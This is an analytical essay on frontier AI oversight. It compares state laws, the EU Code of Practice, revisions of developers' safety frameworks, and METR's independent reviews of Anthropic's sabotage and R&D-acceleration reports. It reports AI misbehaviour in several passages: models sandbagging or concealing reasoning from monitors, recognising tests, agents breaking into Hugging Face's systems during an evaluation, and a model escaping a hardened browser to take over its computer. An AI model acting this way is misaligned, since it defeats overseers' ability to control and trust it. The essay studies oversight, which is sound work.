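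Similarly, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, in terms much like those Illinois later used, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill became law. The version they passed in June 2025 still had a rule about the model itself, which banned releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which by then had no audit requirement. The amended act no longer contains the ban. Hochul presented the change as creating a common benchmark for the two states, and companies had long complained about facing different rules in each state.

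California added two laws in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, only people on a state registry may carry out what the laws call a "covered AI audit." SB 813 also provides for the state to designate organizations that assess AI systems, under a framework that Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it expected them to add to a patchwork of standards.

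In June, SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check of whether "the AI system or model" complied with state law, or an assessment against a more advanced safety standard. According to Xinhua, the signed laws instead define it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance. The new wording suits SB 53 well, since that law mostly requires companies to follow procedures. An auditor may still test a model if a law sets requirements for the model itself.

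### Laws meant to produce evidence

Supporters of SB 53 can accept much of this criticism, because they see the law as a way to learn what stricter rules should require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but a serious harm may occur while they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that the state can use to write better rules.

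Test methods can go out of date, which is a good argument for not fixing them in a statute. If California had required a particular sabotage test in 2025, models might since have learned to recognize it, and developers would still have to run it. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Carnegie report says that California should not stop at SB 53 and needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

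*California SB 53* (2025) states the Legislature's intent to create more transparency, but adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. It does not present a published framework as proof that a model is safe.

The argument is weaker as a defense of having no audits. Developers produce most of the evidence under SB 53, and they know that a frank report could lead to stricter rules or a lawsuit. If all of them report low risk, the state can't easily tell whether the models are safe or the tests are poor. Even outside auditors who checked only the process would help the state judge how far to trust the reports. Events since 2025 give the defense some support, though, because Illinois adopted an audit requirement within a year of California dropping one, and two of the largest developers supported it.

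A law meant to support learning also needs reports that researchers can compare. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which is a sensible start, but the format won't make results comparable if one developer reports the rate of sabotage per task and another reports only that its model "passed".

### What the EU requires of the model

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods and to look for weaknesses by attacking it themselves. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can do this. It calls for tests of a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) as well as its capabilities.

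The Code addresses some of the ways tests can mislead. Developers should work hard enough to draw out a model's abilities that they don't underestimate them, and should reduce the chance that the model deceives them during testing, for example by performing badly on purpose. Their evaluations should be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. None of the state laws has comparable requirements. If a model passed a sabotage test that it easily recognized as a test, its developer might satisfy California's law by publishing the result, but would have trouble defending it under the Code.

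Developers that follow the Code should have independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. These exceptions are understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that wanted to avoid outside testing would probably try to use them first.

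The Code also includes process duties. Each developer writes a framework and, at least once a year, reviews whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and should go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework and a report on each model, and can challenge criteria that look too lenient.

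The Commission has much stronger powers than the states. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no similar power to order a test if they doubt an audit report.

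The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2, 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but it still has to meet the Act's duties by other means. The EU has the most demanding rules on testing models, but little enforcement experience to show how good a test has to be. "State of the art" is also a modest standard where existing methods are poor, as they still are for detecting a disposition to sabotage research.

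## Is frontier AI oversight drifting toward process audits?

Suppose a developer promises in 2024 not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain hacking test. In 2026 it promises instead that senior staff will weigh all the evidence and write down their reasons. An outsider could check the old promise by running the test. A reviewer checking the new one can confirm that the staff met and recorded their reasons, or can try to redo the judgment, which takes far more access and skill. The developer may well be making better decisions, but if reviewers only check the records, oversight has drifted toward process audits.

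A drift like this should leave three signs:

- Developers' commitments become easier to satisfy with documents alone.
- Thresholds that developers fixed in advance give way to judgments they make at the time.
- Outside reviewers give opinions only on whether a developer followed its own text.

Judging fairly whether oversight is drifting toward process audits means also counting changes in the other direction, such as firmer limits or more outside testing of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since first publishing them, so anyone can compare the wording of the different versions.

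### From thresholds to judgment

Anthropic has moved furthest toward process audits. Its first policy, from September 2023, named evaluations in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and the best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped some numerical requirements, including one about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities.

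Anthropic's first year under the policy helps explain why it found fixed rules frustrating. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short that year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The missing techniques seem much more serious because they could make a dangerous model look weak, but a reviewer who only counted breaches would have weighted both equally. Anthropic extended the deadline to six months and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

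In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had listed the controls the company would need for future, more capable models. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's critique, identifies flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

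In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the new policy with the previous version. They identify the biggest loss as the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. That commitment was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also argues that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive controls.

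Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. This worry seems right, because any company that wants to promise less could make the same argument about honesty.

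Anthropic still has some numerical thresholds. A model crosses the one for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat this threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

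No outsider could check this by running a test. The framework sets a number, but nobody can measure the quantity directly, so someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and decide how much of the difference automation explains. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February the company had already said that ruling out an older research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

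OpenAI's framework has changed in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reported that it originally ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI replaced that rule in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Automated tests still have "indicative thresholds" set in advance, but the release decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal safety group advises the company's leaders on that decision.

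OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to confirm this rigorously, conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. An auditor could easily check that OpenAI announced the change, but would find it much harder to check whether overall risk would rise.

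### What happened when a model reached the top level

The framework's strictest rule, for "Critical" capability, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

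Other OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned run, and needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

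OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It used the April 2025 definition of Critical, although in that version of the framework OpenAI had expected to make a further update before any model reached that level.

It is hard to decide whether OpenAI complied with its rule. The company slowed development and paused some of it, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Its duty to halt would have ended once it had specified adequate safeguards, and it is unclear whether that duty applied at all to a model that only might be Critical. A compliance reviewer could spend weeks on these points without learning whether Astra was safe.

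The episode is evidence both for and against drift. The definition of a dangerous capability was fixed in advance, and it worked as intended by triggering a costly delay. But during the delay, OpenAI still had to judge what would count as enough protection.

Google DeepMind has changed its framework less. It dates version 1.0 to May 2024 and version 3.1 to April 2026. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarizes the 2025 text as requiring tests of how close a model is to certain critical capability levels. The overview of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still begins with identifying capability levels.

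The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the latest version of the framework tightens security by adding protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis also calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability. Google DeepMind therefore relies on judgment too, but not clearly more than it did before.

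### Promises that a document can keep

Anthropic's commitment on sabotage, for example, became easier to satisfy on paper. Under its previous policy, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For models in a position to commit serious sabotage, it now plans to "detail the state of our AI systems' capabilities and propensities" in its risk reports, along with its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic could keep that promise by publishing an accurate report, even if the model it described were dangerous.

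The policy still contains the more demanding standard that developers should make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But this standard is now a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee it.

Some commitments have moved away from process and toward results. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with standards that the safeguards have to meet, so a reviewer has to check whether they work. A newer goal, which meeting minutes could not verify, is for its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. OpenAI's 2025 revision introduced two internal reports for each major release, but it also requires staff to choose how to measure each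 safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach.

The developers' legal compliance documents may matter more than any of these changes. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains its main account of how it manages severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents, partly because statutes define catastrophic risk differently than its own policy does.

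A company that wants to experiment with ambitious goals has a sensible reason to keep them out of its legal document, since it may not want every missed goal to become a legal violation. But if regulators and auditors treat only the legal document as the framework, audits will leave out the most demanding promises. Developers would also have a reason to move anything risky out of the legal document.

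These examples show that some of Anthropic's commitments have become easier to satisfy with documents, but not how far the commitments as a whole have shifted in that direction. Measuring that would require sorting every commitment in each version by whether documents alone could satisfy it.

### An alleged breach of California's law

Even a promise that looks firm can be hard to enforce if its wording is unclear. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI denied the allegation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

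OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act on their own for long periods.

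Both readings have some support in the text. The requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy, which favors the watchdog's reading. However, the neighboring description of the risk mentions a model's ability to get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a separate table links misalignment reports to that ability. The watchdog's reading is more natural, because a safety requirement should not depend on a condition that readers have to find in another column.

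OpenAI's defense depends partly on how long the model can work without direction, which testers can examine. So this compliance dispute could lead to a test of the model's properties. But the legal question is only whether OpenAI kept its promise, not whether the model was dangerous.

### What the gradings measure

Several groups have graded the frameworks, but mostly before the 2026 revisions. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessments, governance and plans for controlling much more capable AI.

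| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− | C |

Lily Stelling and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, used a more detailed method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

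Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development. Vague thresholds were already common before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite looks less like a sudden drop in standards, although it removed a commitment that many people had relied on.

These scores can't show whether frameworks are drifting. Researchers would have to apply the same criteria to an old and a new version of each framework. The Future of Life Institute's grades come closer because the institute repeats its assessment. But each grade combines frameworks with many other factors, and a rise from C to C+ could come from any of them.

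Scores based on written frameworks also have the weakness of any document review. A company can improve its score by writing a better document, and a company that admits it may not keep a promise could lose marks for its candor. The scores are still useful for comparing what companies have promised, which an auditor needs to know before checking whether they kept those promises.

### What outside reviewers may judge

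Anthropic's policy provides for two different kinds of outside review, one of which is clearly a process audit. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

In the other review, introduced in 2026, experts with no financial interest in Anthropic read a risk report with almost nothing removed. They go well beyond checking conformity: they judge whether the reasoning is sound, explain where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But it is required to commission this review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has important information redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

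Anthropic now plans for broader outside opinions, even as its thresholds have become looser. These changes fit together because when a developer decides by argument instead of by a fixed test, someone independent needs to judge the argument. A flexible framework could be better than either version of the old arrangement if it comes with a thorough adequacy review, but it would be worse with only a procedural review, because a reviewer could no longer even check whether the company had respected its own limit.

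The audits Illinois will require from 2028 need only cover compliance. The closest precedent already in operation is the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Most of the first reports came out in late 2024, and auditors found that several platforms had failed at least one duty.

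The criteria for these audits come mainly from the law instead of the platforms' own policies. Some duties are easy to verify, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. Others require a judgment about results, such as the duty to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to children or elections. Auditors may test a platform's algorithms, but the platform also gives them the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself. With no agreed standard for "effective", an auditor may be tempted to rely on those benchmarks, which would mean judging the platform by its own standards.

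Auditors also declined to reach conclusions on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Their caution was reasonable, since the Commission had more power to get evidence and might contradict them. But an independent opinion on those duties would have been especially informative.

Some researchers expected this sort of caution before the first reports appeared. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned that the standard methods of traditional audit firms could displace more ambitious technical work. Civil society groups complained that the platforms' first risk assessments contained too little data to show whether safety measures worked. The precedent suggests that auditors may not judge results even when the law requires it, especially if they have no shared way to measure them.

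### Most outside assessments still look at models

The best evidence against drift is that outsiders mostly examine AI models and rarely examine the companies that make them, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Power's argument. Brundage and colleagues found this when they surveyed current practice in January 2026. On their scale of assurance levels, the most thorough assessments now in use reach only the lowest level, where assessors can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. The next level adds a broader look at the company.

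Power's explanation may still be right, because it depends on which evidence is easy to get. A hospital auditor could ask for committee minutes but could not judge the surgery. Anyone with an account can send an AI model thousands of prompts, but almost no outsider can see the developer's committee minutes, which is partly why outsiders test models. Most assessments rely on publicly available information and products. If an assessor wants more access, the developer typically sets the terms in a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

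Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes in the UK and the US have used these tests before release to find safety problems that developers then fixed.

Developers' own reports also contain many property tests, and developers sometimes base decisions on them. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical because of what it did in tests, including breaking out of a hardened browser and taking control of the underlying computer. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, versus 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

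OpenAI chose and ran these tests itself, and a model that passes simulated traps could still misbehave elsewhere. Still, a company that was substituting paperwork for evidence about its models would not publish figures like these, and it would have even less reason to delay a valuable product because of them.

Some of OpenAI's newer rules are also more precise than the ones they supplement. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. An auditor could check records of past alerts, or plant a fake breach and see what staff do.

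The evidence for drift is therefore stronger in what developers promise than in what outsiders examine.

| Sign | Finding so far | What would measure it better |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that documents alone can satisfy | Present in parts of Anthropic's policy, mixed at OpenAI, unmeasured at Google DeepMind | A count of such commitments in every version |
| Judgment in place of fixed thresholds | Present at Anthropic and OpenAI, with no clear increase at Google DeepMind | The same scoring criteria applied to old and new versions |
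| Outside opinions limited to the developer's own text | Absent as a general pattern, but present in Anthropic's annual procedural review | A yearly count of outside reviews, sorted by what the reviewers examined |

Process audits of AI companies are still so rare that more of them would mostly fill a gap. They would become a problem if they began to replace model tests, for example if a developer with a clean compliance report gave outside testers less time or access. No one has measured whether that is happening. The first audits under Illinois's law are more than a year away.

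## Reviews with access to models and internal evidence

Outsiders who test a released model can learn how it behaves in the situations they try, but not why its developer concluded that it was safe. That conclusion usually depends on material only the developer has, such as logs of internal use, training details and results from unreleased models. One remedy is to let independent experts read this material and judge whether it supports that conclusion. The value of their opinion depends on what they saw and what they had to take the developer's word for.

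### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors see more at each higher level and take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditors can see | What they take on trust | Duration | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, which they can query with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months | Already |
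| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several systems in more depth, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is deliberately deceiving them | Months at least | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | The inner workings of every model, and any system, decision or employee they ask about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
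| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers never imagined | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment in the necessary tools. Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

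Suppose a developer claims that its model won't sabotage research. AAL-1 auditors could run their own sabotage tests for three weeks and report that they found nothing. They probably wouldn't notice if the developer had left its worst results out of the documents it gave them. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, which should expose cherry-picking, and use a statistical signature to confirm that customers get the version the auditors tested. AAL-3 auditors would follow training runs as they happened and could discover a large run that nobody had mentioned. AAL-4 is for a company or country that may be actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

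They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The levels mainly protect against a careless or dishonest company, and do less when a company has misjudged its model's disposition. Even at AAL-3, the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. Deeper access lets auditors learn what the developer knows, but property tests have limits for auditors as well as developers.

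### True findings that mislead

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can happen when an auditor tests one well-behaved model out of many, or a setup that the company later changes.

Reviewers can also wrongly judge a system safe because its parts are safe on their own. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm as part of an agent that takes a long series of actions. They can make the opposite mistake by overestimating the risk from a model with worrying abilities when good controls keep that risk low.

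The same error can occur with security, because a company may guard its public product well but its model weights badly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company can account for only 80% of the computing it used last year, the other 20% may reflect poor bookkeeping or a model the auditors don't know about. Records of who wrote a test report, and under what pressure, help auditors decide how much to trust it. An auditor at this level therefore does much of what a process auditor does, but uses the results to judge the risk.

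The argument is convincing but incomplete, because an auditor with a fixed budget who covers the whole company has less time for difficult questions about any one claim. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports each concentrate on one argument instead.

### The 2025 sabotage report

Bowman and colleagues argued in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they considered nine ways it could happen, such as a model hiding a flaw in code to help a later model, or corrupting the data used to train its successors. Their case against all nine rested on three claims about Opus 4:

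- It was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR spent about two months on the review. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its judgment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. These concerned, for example, whether the model had ever seemed to do badly on a test on purpose, and whether training had penalized it for writing about misbehavior in its reasoning. The second question matters because a model trained that way may stop mentioning misbehavior without behaving any better, and staff who monitor its reasoning would then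 see less of the misbehavior.

Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best example of what access can achieve, since METR could hardly have found the problem by testing the model, and Anthropic found the evidence only after METR questioned its first answer.

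For each major claim in Anthropic's report, METR rated whether the information was adequate and the reasoning sound, and said whether it agreed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version, written after Anthropic revised the report, listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

Two of the three remaining significant issues were about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal a motive, or to recognize a test, without writing out its reasoning first. If so, the clean results on the alignment tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

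METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the disagreements may matter more for later reports.

METR also relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts would match. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one person, whose account was consistent with the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into different models. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, METR read the kind of internal argument that an AAL-2 auditor would see, but had to trust the company almost as much as an AAL-1 auditor would.

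### A conclusion that rested on a survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the risk that its models could automate AI research and make it move too fast for people to manage. The models were by then doing so well on Anthropic's tests for this that the results were no longer very informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the risk was low mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

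METR (2026) judged that this section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion false. The judgment is still useful to the public because a developer can be right about a risk for poor reasons and then use the same reasons for the next model.

The reports sometimes changed while METR was reviewing them. METR published two versions of its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one for the February 11 text and one for a revision it received on March 3. For that review, METR (2026) read five passages that the public could not see and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

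### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR began its most ambitious review, of Anthropic, in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR received data on training stages, computing use and the scores of unreleased models. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

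METR wanted to know how much the improvement of Anthropic's models had sped up, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

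The figure is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR settled on a speed-up of around 2 for well-specified tasks but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

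It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier rate.

Including internal scores from the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

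METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

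METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated the speed-up by leaving out how close that estimate was to that threshold.

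The precise number matters because a doubling of speed would cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company can cross it by either observing or expecting such a doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

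On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The statement came five days after METR published its assessment, but METR's work may not have prompted it. Anthropic had already said in its filing, earlier in the week METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its position also differs from Cotra's, since a company can expect a doubling without agreeing that one has happened.

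### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

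Readers can therefore follow the argument from the capabilities index but can't check much of the evidence that persuaded METR. This matters more because METR says much of that hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. An AAL-2 auditor would normally see records of computing use, so the assessment fell short of that level here, although it went well beyond AAL-1 in other respects.

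### What a compliance audit would and would not have found

A compliance auditor looking at Anthropic's February report could have confirmed that the company assessed the risk, reached a conclusion and published it. Relying on 16 employees would not have been a breach unless the framework required better evidence. The auditor also wouldn't have had much reason to question the 2025 answer about training pressure, because understanding why that answer mattered requires some knowledge of how models learn. The August wording is a less clear case. Illinois auditors will have to check for misleading statements as well as compliance with the framework, and one who compared the public and private reports might object to such a sentence.

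A compliance auditor could also have found problems that METR's reviews did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that someone could plausibly have caught by listing every system that needed the filters and checking whether they were on, which takes more patience than expertise. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, so its staff had no particular reason to check the filters.

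Anthropic told METR in 2025 that it had received no reports of employees breaking its safety policy in ways related to sabotage, and METR repeated the statement. A compliance auditor could have asked to see the records of such reports and interviewed the people who handle them.

Neither kind of check has so far addressed a change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, because the company is following its current framework. To judge whether the new threshold is sensible, a reviewer would need help from biologists and permission to question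 the framework itself.

### Whether reviews like these can become routine

Cost is probably the weakest objection for large developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. METR's work on acceleration took only about 27 person-weeks, although Anthropic's staff also spent time finding data and answering questions.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the evidence could help malicious users or competitors, so the company would rather show it to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible compromise if readers have reason to trust the evaluators. The amount of secrecy also varies. METR found the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report small and mostly justified, which left readers much better off than they were in November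 2026. A second team with the same access could check the first team's work without publishing any secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full audit report, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for METR's.

The most serious objection is that the developer can refuse the reviewer's requests. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's decision to drop the computing check supports this, since METR could not insist on it. METR itself has noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

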